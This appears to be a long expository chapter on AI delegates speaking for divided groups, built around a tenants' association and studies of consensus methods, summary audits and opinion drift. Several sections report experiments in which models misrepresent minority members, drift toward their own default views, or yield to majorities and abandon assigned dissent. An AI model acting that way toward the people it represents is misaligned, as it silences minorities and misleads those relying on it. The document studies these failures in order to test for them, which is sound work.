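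The committee could merge small cells before publishing, or let an independent tester see the answers and report only whether the delegate passed. Both protect members, but merging can hide the group that the delegate misrepresents. With three people on the ground floor, the committee would do better to speak to each in private than to test a delegate on them.

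## What is lost when a divided group gets one position?

Suppose the tenants' delegate knows exactly how the 1,000 members are divided over the lift. The landlord still expects one answer, and what happens to the 150 pensioners depends on how the delegate arrives at it.

### Majority, median, compromise or recorded dissent

If the delegate reports the majority view and most working-age members oppose the lift, its letter opposes the lift. The letter leaves out the pensioners' demand, and would also leave it out if there were 400 of them.

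When the answer is a quantity, the delegate can take the median, which is the middle answer when all the members' answers are put in order. Suppose every working-age member wants 10 percent of the building budget spent on the lift and every pensioner wants 50. The median is 10 percent, and it would still be 10 if the pensioners wanted 90. The average would rise from 16 percent to 22, but using it gives a pensioner who wants 50 a reason to say 90.

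A compromise text uses words that both groups can accept, such as "the building should suit tenants of every age". The pensioners can sign this, but so can a landlord who doesn't intend to install a lift.

With recorded dissent, the delegate rejects the lift but adds that most pensioners object, and explains why. The pensioners still lose the decision, but nobody can later claim that they agreed to it. The landlord learns that the association is divided, so the committee may prefer to record the dissent in its report to members instead of the letter.

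Without such a record, an agreement is weak evidence of who wanted it. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) analyze human institutions that decide by consensus, where a proposal passes if nobody vetoes it. Members can support a proposal or stand aside. Those who stand aside may mildly like it, or they may oppose it but think blocking it is not worth the consequences. If $D$ of $M$ agreed decisions have a documented stand-aside and $E$ have documented support from everyone, the share that passed with somebody standing aside lies between $D/M$ and $1 - E/M$. For example, if the association's minutes cover 20 agreed decisions and record a stand-aside in 3 and full support in 5, that share could be anywhere from 15 to 75 percent.

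A veto would protect the pensioners, but the other 850 members would also have one, so the member least willing to let a proposal pass would set the limit for everyone. Consensus also seems to favor existing arrangements over new ones, such as a lift. In van Elteren and Kleshnina's sample of papers from the Antarctic Treaty meetings, 80 percent of proposals to revise an arrangement led to an adopted decision at the same meeting, compared with 38 percent of proposals for something new.

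### A platform where delegates write the common position

HABERMOLT, a public platform where agents join discussions on behalf of absent users, shows how delegates can produce a single position. By late May 2026, it had accumulated 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

An agent first interviews its user and records what it learns in a free-text document, its memory. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It writes a short opinion on the user's behalf, and after reading everyone's opinions it may propose a statement for the whole group. Every agent then ranks all the proposed statements, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner. It compares statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other wins. If none does, it compares chains of pairwise victories. Users can edit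 the memory, opinion, ranking or proposed statement at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result.

In the tenants' association, a statement against the lift would win if 850 agents ranked it first, however the other 150 ranked it. The platform instructs agents to propose common ground, so any protection for the pensioners would have to come from the wording of the statements.

Low and colleagues measured how much the opinions in a discussion resembled one another, using cosine similarity, which is higher for texts closer in meaning. The 766 opinions that agents wrote unaided averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the 33 that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unaided opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the uniformity is probably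 not specific to one model. Agents with longer profiles wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike (a correlation of 0.15), although users with long profiles may be a narrower group.

This is only indirect evidence that the agents misrepresented anyone. Users of such a platform may agree with each other, and those who were interviewed on a topic may have had more distinctive views about it. Texts on the same subject in the same style can also score as similar when their positions differ, while a delegate that invented a different opinion for every user would score well. The tenants could test this directly by having 60 members write their own opinions before seeing what their delegates wrote. If readers can't match the delegates' texts to the right members, the interviews have made little difference.

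### Statements that everyone accepts and statements that commit someone

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing the group's statement, using the opinions from ten discussions. Two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as judges. To score representativeness, a judge read each agent's profile and opinion, then chose between the method's statement and a baseline that a single model call had written from all the opinions. The score is the share of these choices that the method won. For actionability, the judges rated each statement from 1, a bare principle, to 5, a drafted policy. The table shows five of the ten methods:

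| Method | Representative, GPT judge | Representative, Claude judge | Actionable, GPT judge | Actionable, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call (baseline) | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One model call, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| HABERMOLT's own method | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Model writes 15 options, agents rank them | 24% | 36% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Statement easiest to disagree with | 13% | 11% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

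HABERMOLT's own method gave the most representative statements, and the instruction to be specific gave the most actionable ones. Low and colleagues conclude that no method is best on both measures. A statement that stays close to what everybody shares tends to become generic, while one that names who must do what by when loses the support of some of the group. Hardly any tenants would object to "Accessibility matters," but everyone unwilling to pay for a lift would object to "The landlord will install a lift by June, and rent will rise by 3 percent."

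The size of the trade-off depends on the judge. GPT-5.4-mini rated the specific statements far less representative than the baseline, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them far more representative, and nearly as good as HABERMOLT's own. The experiment didn't include ratings from the users themselves, so it can't show which judge was more accurate.

Users could correct their agents on the platform, but only 8 of the 91 whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one, even though a weekly email pointed each user to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Those who gave feedback mostly softened claims that were too strong, added a consideration the agent had left out, or asked for plainer language. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. A correction can update the agent's memory and so its future opinions, but it leaves similar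 opinions in other discussions unchanged. The platform also cannot distinguish a corrected mistake from a change of mind. With so few people checking, a committee could not treat members' silence as approval.

### How well model judges agree with people

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared model judges with human ones. For each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs and tipping, 300 Americans wrote their opinions, and five models summarized them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary on measures including how well it reflected their perspective. When general-purpose models rated the same summaries from the same people's point of view, their ratings never correlated above 0.4 with the human ratings on any measure.

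The team then trained a small model on 3,600 of the human judgments. Its overall correlation with the remaining judgments was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is still too weak to determine whether a particular pensioner would feel represented. The model was better at ranking the five summarizing models, with a rank correlation of 0.70 overall and 0.60 on representativeness, its weakest dimension.

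With this judge, the team scored summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and looked for minorities in two ways. For each of two questions, they asked 1,000 people whether their opinion differed from most Americans', and they used a program to pick out opinions with unusual content. The two sets overlapped by less than 10 percent. Some people who thought they were in the minority held common views, while some with very rare views, such as one person who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race, didn't see themselves as a minority.

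Both kinds of minority generally scored lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap for people who called themselves a minority reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. Across all ten questions, the opinions the program picked out scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, while the gap for randomly chosen opinions was about 0.001. A gap of 0.036 is equivalent to about 0.3 points on the five-point scale people used. This gap was similar for all 18 models, so choosing a different one would not have helped much.

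The random comparison rules out group size as the cause, but the judge might give unusual opinions lower scores whatever the summary contains. Ratings from people who hold such opinions would show whether it does.

When GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarized up to 1,000 opinions, the order of the opinions made no clear difference. An older abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, on a Stanford website, listed order as a source of bias. The tenants therefore have less reason to worry about whose survey the delegate reads first than about whose opinion is unusual.

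### What a government summary left out

In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) audited the Canadian government's published summaries of a consultation on its AI strategy. The consultation drew more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people, and officials processed them with several language models and human review. Mahajan compared each usable response on two topics, education (about 2,500 responses) and public trust (about 2,750), with the official six-sentence summary.

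If $e_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of participant $i$'s response and $s_j$ does the same for sentence $j$ of the summary, the participant's coverage is

$$c(i) = \max_j \cos(e_i, s_j),$$

the similarity to the closest sentence. Average coverage was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. Six randomly chosen responses, used in place of the summary, would have scored 9 to 10 percent higher. Part of that difference may be style, since one participant's writing probably resembles another's more than it resembles official prose.

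Mahajan counts participants as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below average, which applied to 16.9 percent for education and 15.3 percent for trust. About 16 percent of any bell-shaped distribution lies that far below its average, so these totals mean little, but the differences between groups are more informative. The exclusion rate was 88 percent among 193 people who distrusted technology and its oversight, 79 percent among 173 critics of educational technology, and zero among 335 people who wrote about workforce skills. Mahajan calls the result manufactured consensus, meaning apparent agreement that comes from filtering out dissent. However, the filtering was uneven, since a group of 304 people skeptical of AI in education had an exclusion rate under 1 percent.

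Short responses also had lower coverage, which would matter for pensioners who answer a survey in one line. When Mahajan repeated the measurement with two other programs for representing meaning, individual scores changed noticeably, but the same groups still scored poorly.

Mahajan also extracted key phrases from the summaries and the participants' responses. About 77 to 83 percent of the summaries' phrases matched something participants had written, but only 13 to 18 percent of the participants' phrases matched anything in the summaries. He regards this as inconsistent with fair compression. But the low figure is partly due to length, because six sentences could never hold all of the participants' phrases, which numbered more than 2,000. A delegate's letter can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the pensioners, so a check for invented claims would not catch the omission.

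The audit removed responses in French, so it can't show how the summaries treated French speakers. It also didn't include a summary written without AI for comparison, which might have left out the same critics.

### Giving a minority its share of the text

One remedy is to write the group's position for the member it serves worst. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a way to search for such a statement, tested with Llama 3.1 8B. The model estimates how likely each participant would be to express a statement as their own opinion, and the lowest estimate is the statement's score. This would stop a delegate from ignoring the pensioners, but it would also give one tenant who objects to everything as much weight as all 150 of them.

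Another remedy is to write several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) develops a procedure that produces a list of $k$ statements for $n$ people and matches each statement to an equal share of them. The list must meet a condition called balanced justified representation. If at least $n/k$ people would all rate the same possible statement at or above a given level, at least one of them must be matched to a statement that he or she rates that highly.

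With 1,000 tenants and five statements, a group needs 200 members to have this guarantee, so the 150 pensioners fall short. The threshold is 167 members with six statements and 143 with seven. The guarantee therefore covers the pensioners only if the committee chooses at least seven statements and the pensioners agree on what they want.

The procedure relies on a model to write statements and predict how people would rate them. Fish and colleagues prove that the procedure meets the condition if the model does both perfectly. They then tried it on abortion policy, condensing 100 Americans' views into five statements and asking 100 other Americans to judge them. Of the second group, 84 said the statement matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. These ratings from people are stronger evidence than a model judge's scores.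 But each person rated a statement matched to them, which is easier to like than a single text for everybody.

A list can also mislead about how common each view is. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up that uses GPT-4o, gives the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would make the group look evenly split. The paper's method divides a word limit in proportion to the number of people who hold each view, so the pensioners would get about 30 words of a 200-word letter. It beat four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality in tests on drug reviews and an online public discussion.

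The landlord can't learn from either version what the association will accept. A list of seven statements is a good briefing for the tenants' negotiator, but nobody can sign it as a contract.

### Giving a minority its share of the budget

When the decision is about money, a voting rule can divide the outcome. Under a rule called equal shares, every voter controls an equal part of the budget, and a project wins only if its supporters can pay for it from their parts. If the tenants have \$100,000 for improvements, each controls \$100 and the pensioners together control \$15,000. The pensioners could buy handrails that no one else voted for, but a \$90,000 lift would need 900 supporters. Equal shares therefore protects a minority only when its members can afford what they want from their combined parts. The usual rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out, which could leave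 the pensioners with nothing.

In *Generative AI voting* (2024, published in EPJ Data Science in 2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested how AI voters affect both rules. They used six models, all now old, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, and data from US national elections and a 2023 vote on local projects in Aarau, Switzerland. The models' ballots matched real voters' choices 84.5 percent of the time in the two-way US elections. In Aarau, where voters had many projects to choose from, the figure was 5.7 percent for the actual vote and 28 percent for an earlier survey.

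The winning projects from the human and AI votes matched much better than the ballots did. Under equal shares and a related proportional rule, agreement between the winners averaged 69.9 percent, 31.6 percent higher than under the popularity rule. The advantage was 22.8 percent when the team compared equal numbers of winners.

Majumdar and colleagues present this as resilience to AI errors, but it is weak evidence of how well the models represented anyone. Cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. In Aarau, 84 percent of the winners stayed the same when 80 percent of the voters were missing. If removing most of the voters hardly changes the result, replacing them with inaccurate models may not change it much either. The errors still matter to the voters they misrepresent, and support for projects that help the elderly was one of the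 traits that predicted a mismatch between a voter and the model.

### Statements for a divided party

Political parties also have to present one position for members who disagree. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, using their votes, speeches and other records from 2003 to 2023. For each of 12 later popular votes, a mediator model, GPT-5.6-luna, drafted statements meant to bridge a party's internal differences. The lawmakers' agents, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, listed what each draft had omitted or distorted, and the mediator revised it over five rounds.

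To score a statement, Gudiño-Rosero sorted each party's lawmakers into factions based on how they had voted. If $\bar r_k$ is faction $k$'s average rating of how well the statement represents it, from 1 to 5, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of factions with } \bar r_k \ge 3.75}{\text{number of factions}}.$$

Coverage weights every faction equally, whatever its size. If working-age tenants rated a letter 4.5 and pensioners rated it 2.5, the average over all members could still be 4.2, but coverage would be only one half.

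The table shows how often the drafts clearly covered more factions than the party's own press release. The middle column repeats the comparison using ratings that a model produced from the lawmakers' speeches about the same proposals. The last column shows how closely the two kinds of rating agreed when applied to press releases.

| Party | Drafts did better, agents' ratings | Drafts did better, speech-based ratings | Correlation between ratings |
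|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | – |

The result holds up best for the Social Democrats and Greens. For the Liberals, most of the advantage disappears when the other ratings are used. No lawmaker rated the drafts or the press releases. The comparison also favors the drafts, because the mediator revised them in response to the same agents that scored them, while the parties wrote their press releases to persuade voters.

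Gudiño-Rosero points out that high coverage can hide disagreement. A statement may present a minority's concern as if the whole party shared it, so voters never learn there was a dispute. He suggests that future versions state the party's recommendation and then list the points on which its representatives disagree, which is the tenants' option of recorded dissent. Nobody has yet tested whether coverage would stay high in that format.

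### Two tests with real members

The committee can check whether the delegate's text keeps each subgroup's main demand. Before the delegate writes anything, the committee asks pensioners and working-age members separately what matters most to them. Suppose the pensioners answer "no rent rise without a lift". Readers who don't know where each draft came from then mark whether it makes that demand in full, weakens it, only mentions the subject or leaves it out. "We care about accessibility" mentions the subject without making the demand, and a similarity score could easily miss the difference. Because a model's wording varies from run to run, the committee should check perhaps 20 drafts and report the results for each subgroup.

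The test should also show the text to real members and ask whether they support it, could live with it or object to it. Recording these answers separately prevents reluctant acceptance from being counted as support. Suppose 80 percent of working-age members and 45 percent of pensioners either support the letter or could live with it, a gap of 35 points.

Some of that gap may be unavoidable, because no single letter can please two groups that want opposite things. To find out how much, the committee can have its secretary write a letter from the same survey and show members both letters without saying who wrote which. If the secretary's letter also leaves a gap of 35 points, replacing the delegate with a person won't help the pensioners. If it leaves a gap of 10, at least 25 points of the delegate's gap were avoidable.

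Members won't want to rate every draft, so the committee may still use a model judge to narrow them down. The committee should first compare the judge's scores with members' ratings separately for each subgroup. A judge that predicts working-age members' ratings well but pensioners' ratings poorly could, without anyone noticing, choose the drafts that pensioners like least.

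## Does a delegate keep its position when others argue?

Suppose the tenants approve a letter asking for the lift, and the landlord's agent replies that building one would mean a year of noise and dust. The delegate may keep asking for the lift, make a partial concession or drop the request. Models that speak for other people often change position in such exchanges, but in several experiments from 2026 they changed about as much when nobody argued with them, and some models conceded far more readily than others.

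### Distance from the members, round by round

To measure drift, a tester needs the members' position at each stage as well as the delegate's. Let $d_t$ be the delegate's answer to a fixed question after round $t$ of a debate, and $h_t$ the average answer of real members who have heard the same debate up to that point. Drift is the delegate's distance from the members after that round, less its distance at the start:

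$$\text{drift}_t = |d_t - h_t| - |d_0 - h_0|.$$

Subtracting the starting distance excludes errors the delegate made before anyone spoke. If the delegate predicts a distribution of answers, the tester can use the Wasserstein distance instead of the difference between averages. This would also detect a debate in which the average stays the same but the disagreement disappears.

Some published measures don't include the members' own views. *SPASM* (2026), for example, compares a simulated person's answers during a conversation with the answers it gave beforehand. This measures how much the answers change, which alone can't show whether a delegate is faithful. The same argument might have persuaded real members, in which case a delegate that kept its original position would no longer represent their views.

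Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared models' movement with people's. In 2019, a project called America in One Room brought 526 registered voters together to discuss five policy areas with balanced briefing materials, and surveyed them before and after. Wali and Tayyab built personas from 13 facts about each voter and gave them the briefing. On five questions about the opposing party's supporters, scored from 0 to 10, a rise mostly means more hostility:

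| | Change in score | Gap from the voters' change |
|---|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile when the voters became less so. Three other models' personas moved in the same direction as the voters but five to seven times as far. DeepSeek V3 came closest because its personas, like the voters, hardly moved. A low drift score is therefore weak evidence of good judgment unless the test includes arguments that change members' minds. The comparison isn't exact, because the voters also talked to each other while the personas only read.

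Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both moved by −0.75, more than three times as far as the voters had moved after days spent on politics, so something other than the arguments was changing the models' answers.

### How much of the movement is persuasion?

The tenants could use a control to check for such movement. Suppose their delegate starts at the pensioners' real average of 3.5 on the lift question and debates the landlord's agent for three rounds. The committee then runs the delegate again without showing it anyone else's statements, and shows the original debate to a group of real pensioners.

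| | Before | After | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate in the debate | 3.5 | 2.7 | −0.8 |
| Delegate that hears nobody | 3.5 | 2.9 | −0.6 |
| Pensioners who hear the debate | 3.5 | 3.3 | −0.2 |

The delegate's drift is $|2.7-3.3| - |3.5-3.5| = 0.6$. It moves 0.6 points without any opponent and the debate adds another 0.2, so three-quarters of its movement is not persuasion. The debate also moves the pensioners by 0.2 points. A committee that read only the transcript would probably conclude that the landlord's agent had argued well.

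This split is an illustration, not an established method. It assumes that the two effects can be added together, but a delegate talking to itself may raise the landlord's objections unprompted, leaving it less to learn from the debate. The pensioners need a control too, because people also change their answers when asked twice. A movement of 0.2 points is hard to detect with 60 of the 150 pensioners, because the margin of error on their average is about 0.26 points. The committee should therefore ask the same pensioners before and after instead of comparing two different groups.

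Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, make a similar subtraction, though without human answers. They had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds, then repeated the survey rounds without discussion. Repetition and discussion sometimes had opposite effects. With moderately firm personas, GPT-4.1's agents grew further apart without discussion, and the standard deviation of their opinions rose from 0.47 to 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. With discussion, they grew closer together, and it fell to 0.34. Claude Opus 5's agents lost most of their disagreement either way, ending at 0.14 without discussion and 0.16 with it.

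### From fading instructions to attractor states

Early work on drift tested whether a model keeps following its instructions. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li and colleagues (2024) gave two chatbots separate instructions and let them talk for eight rounds. They checked whether a chatbot still obeyed by asking it a probe question and, for example, measuring whether it replied in French. LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023, drifted significantly within the eight rounds, according to Ko and Geiping's summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). A delegate could drift from its mandate in the same way.

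Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024) found in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* that debating agents drift toward the model's default view. They staged debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a third agent with no party, whose views showed that default, and had all three repeatedly rate their views from 0 to 10. With GPT-3.5, when the default leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side gave up much of its position. When the default leaned neither way, the partisans met in the middle. The partisans drifted toward the default even when the third agent took no part, so its arguments can't have been the only cause. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports a similar imbalance across several models, with the Republican agent moving toward neutral while the Democrat stayed fairly stable.

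Persona drift, a model's gradual departure from its assigned character, depends partly on the subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal signals of three open-weight models as they moved away from their usual assistant character. The models drifted most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and stayed stable in conversations about coding. A delegate that holds steady on a repair schedule could still waver when a pensioner's isolation comes up, so a test has to cover the subjects of the actual talks.

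Ko and Geiping studied what happens when two different models debate. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and first let each model debate a copy of itself. Each model's statements tended to end in their own region of meaning and style, whatever the topic, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. They then paired different models and measured how far each moved toward its partner's region. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the places where models A and B end when they debate themselves, and $m_A$ is where A ends when it debates B, the pull on A is

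$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 means the partner has not pulled A toward its own region, and 1 means it has pulled A all the way there. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. The landlord's choice of model could therefore affect how the tenants' delegate talks.

Much of this pull concerned style. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's partners began to comment more on the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping tracked the models' positions with a separate questionnaire. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models mostly softened toward neutral whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT agents told to oppose a proposal ended up more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout. The debates had no human benchmark, so they don't show whether real people would have changed their positions.

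### Six Koreans who talk to themselves

The deliberation half of the Korean study by Jang and colleagues used stricter controls. They had six of their simulated citizens debate a policy question, three on each side. Each agent read the discussion so far and spoke once per round for three rounds. Before the debate and after every round, each agent reported its position in a survey that the other agents did not see.

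Between 35 and 50 percent of the agents changed position. On six of the seven questions where the agents could start evenly split, a clear majority formed. As the debate went on, the agents answered each other's points more often and gave more reasons, so the transcripts looked like people changing their minds after listening.

To check, Jang and colleagues ran a sealed monologue, in which each agent took the same number of turns but saw only its own earlier statements. The table shows how many of six GPT-6-sol agents, on average, ended up favoring the first position after starting from three:

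| Question (first position) | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare before better teaching | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
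| Easier home loans before housing quotas | 5.70 | 5.55 |

Most changes of side didn't require other speakers. Across the six models, 41 to 50 percent of agents changed side in debates and 39 to 44 percent in monologues. In five of the models, the average difference between debate and monologue was reliably less than half an agent per room. Other speakers had some effect, mostly on penalties, the one question that had divided the GPT-6-sol personas beforehand.

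In another control, the re-ask, the agents answered the survey again without anyone speaking. GPT-6-sol's agents changed 16 percent of their answers, but the rooms stayed close to an even split, so random variation can't explain the large majorities. Writing out an argument seems to have been enough to move many agents toward the side the model already favored.

Starting positions often made little difference to where the rooms ended up. On six of the seven questions, rooms that began unanimous for one side ended close to rooms that began unanimous for the other. In the most extreme case, six GPT-6-luna agents who all started out preferring better teaching ended up unanimous for more childcare. On five of the seven questions, the real public's view fell outside the range of positions where GPT-6-sol rooms ended.

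One extra line in the prompt stopped most of this. When the agents' first speaking prompt restated their starting position, far fewer changed side:

| Model | Changed side, nothing restated | Changed side, position restated | Same restated debate, own turns hidden in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 48% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-6-luna | 49% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40% | 1% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 44% | 9% | 47% |
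| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 44% | 5% | 32% |

For the last column, the team removed each agent's own statements from the transcript and then surveyed the agents about the same debates. In five models, 32 to 65 percent of the agents changed sides. The restated line had worked mainly by influencing what the agents wrote next, and the agents then stayed consistent with what they had written. Jang and colleagues don't claim to know why. The agents may have persuaded themselves by repeating reasons, or they may have treated the restated line as an order.

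### The Shin-Kori test

None of this shows how far a delegate should move without a comparison to real people who heard the same debate. The 2017 Shin-Kori poll in Korea, about resuming work on two nuclear reactors, provides part of that comparison. Its panel answered a survey before receiving any information, again after studying the materials, and once more after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues divided their 498 agents, built from respondents' records, into 83 groups of six. The agents read short summaries of both sides' cases and then debated for three rounds.

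The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who took a side. The last column applies the drift formula to the first survey and the end of the debate.

| | Before | After summaries | After debate | After monologue | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | +5.0 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | +1.7 |
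| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | −3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | +16.7 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | −15.8 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 started closest to the panel and drifted the most. Qwen-3.8-flash has a negative score because it ended closer to the panel than it started, but it moved in the opposite direction from the panel. Its support for resuming construction fell by 46 points, from far above the panel's level to below it, while the panel's support rose by 2. A tester should therefore report the direction of movement and the starting distance along with the drift. All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel recommended resuming it.

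The panel's percentages held steady, but they exclude undecided members, who fell from 36 percent of the panel at the start to 3 percent at the end. As these members made up their minds, they split in roughly the same proportions as the members who had already decided. When the agents had an undecided option, between 11 and 67 percent chose it at the start, depending on the model, and between 0 and 27 percent chose it after the debate.

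The agents' debate lacked the real process's expert presentations, question sessions and moderators. The comparison also covers only the panel's totals, because the organizers did not release individual answers from the later surveys. Still, the debate ended within 9 points of the monologue for every model, as it had in the policy rooms, so richer arguments might have made little difference to agents that influenced each other so little.

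Jang and colleagues tested this by showing each agent an argument against its position and changing only the argument's label. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 18 percent switched sides when the argument was labeled as another participant's, 34 percent when it was labeled as an expert's, 75 percent when it had no label, and 93 percent when it was labeled as the agent's own previous turn. All six models switched less often when the argument was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label. A tenants' delegate that behaved this way would discount a neighbor's good point and could be badly misled by a mistake in its own notes.

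Models also misjudge which arguments would persuade people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models, playing the poster, got 41 to 46 percent of the replies wrong, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. GPT-5.5 agreed with the real posters most. Some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were too easily persuaded, and others, such as GLM-4.7, were too hard to persuade. Real posters were more open to replies that brought in new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals, so a pensioner's account of a week stuck upstairs might affect her neighbors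 much more than their delegates.

### Dissenters who give in, and dissenters who never dissent

Drift matters most for a delegate whose members are outnumbered. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tested how firmly agents hold a strong position by giving five of them committed personas in favor of the car subsidies, such as a climate scientist who regarded them as a moral necessity, and five committed personas against. Positions ran from −1 to 1:

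| Model | Average movement, no discussion | Average movement, discussion | Still on own side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.11 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side for all 20 rounds. The Korean agents did change sides without hearing anyone, but they wrote arguments during their monologues, while these agents only answered the survey. This control is therefore closer to a re-ask. Discussion here may have moved the agents through what they heard or what they wrote, and the experiment can't separate the two. The committed personas also had their opinion written into the prompt, much like a restated position. That was enough for GPT-4.1 to keep its position, but not for Claude Opus 5, a much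 newer model.

The two sides were equal in that experiment, but Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) tested unequal sides in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*. They had 100 agents debate in pairs whether a ship is still the same ship once every plank has been replaced. In one version, 90 agents began by strongly disagreeing and 10 by strongly agreeing. When agents talked only to the other camp, "agree" became the most common answer in the Llama 3.2 3B population. When they talked only to their own camp, the majority kept its position. Gemma 3 4B agents barely changed their opinions in either case.

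The minority position gained support among Llama agents because the model tends to agree. Cau and colleagues had assigned the "agree" position to the smaller group for this reason. Llama agents also moved toward agreement when the two groups started out equal in size. Once agents could also see their neighbors' opinions, Gemma agents began to move too. With a minority of 10, though, they moved substantially only when every disagreeing agent had only agreeing neighbors.

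Both models are very small, and nobody has a stake in the ship. But the same lean could decide the tenants' debate for the pensioners if the question were "Does the building need a lift?" and against them if it were "Can the building do without one?" The committee can run the debate with both wordings and compare the results.

Other experiments also found large differences between models. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that yielded to a majority ranged from 8 percent for Qwen3.5-4B to 90 percent for a Llama model. The prompt can also encourage yielding. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave four-fifths of the agents in each group a private objection to a policy and told them to share their thoughts while fitting in. With GPT-4o-mini, 55 to 65 percent conformed, whether the group had 10 members or 40. The discussion could therefore suggest support for a policy that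 most of the agents opposed.

Some models assigned to dissent agree with the others before anyone puts pressure on them. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had six families of models draft constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents, with one model playing every character in a session. Half of the 40 sessions included a character called the Hegemon, assigned to oppose the others. Z-AI's Hegemon voted against 94 percent of the provisions, while Mistral's voted against none. Mistral's opening proposals already looked like everyone else's, so it had not given in during the debate. The same was true of a model called Elephant Alpha.

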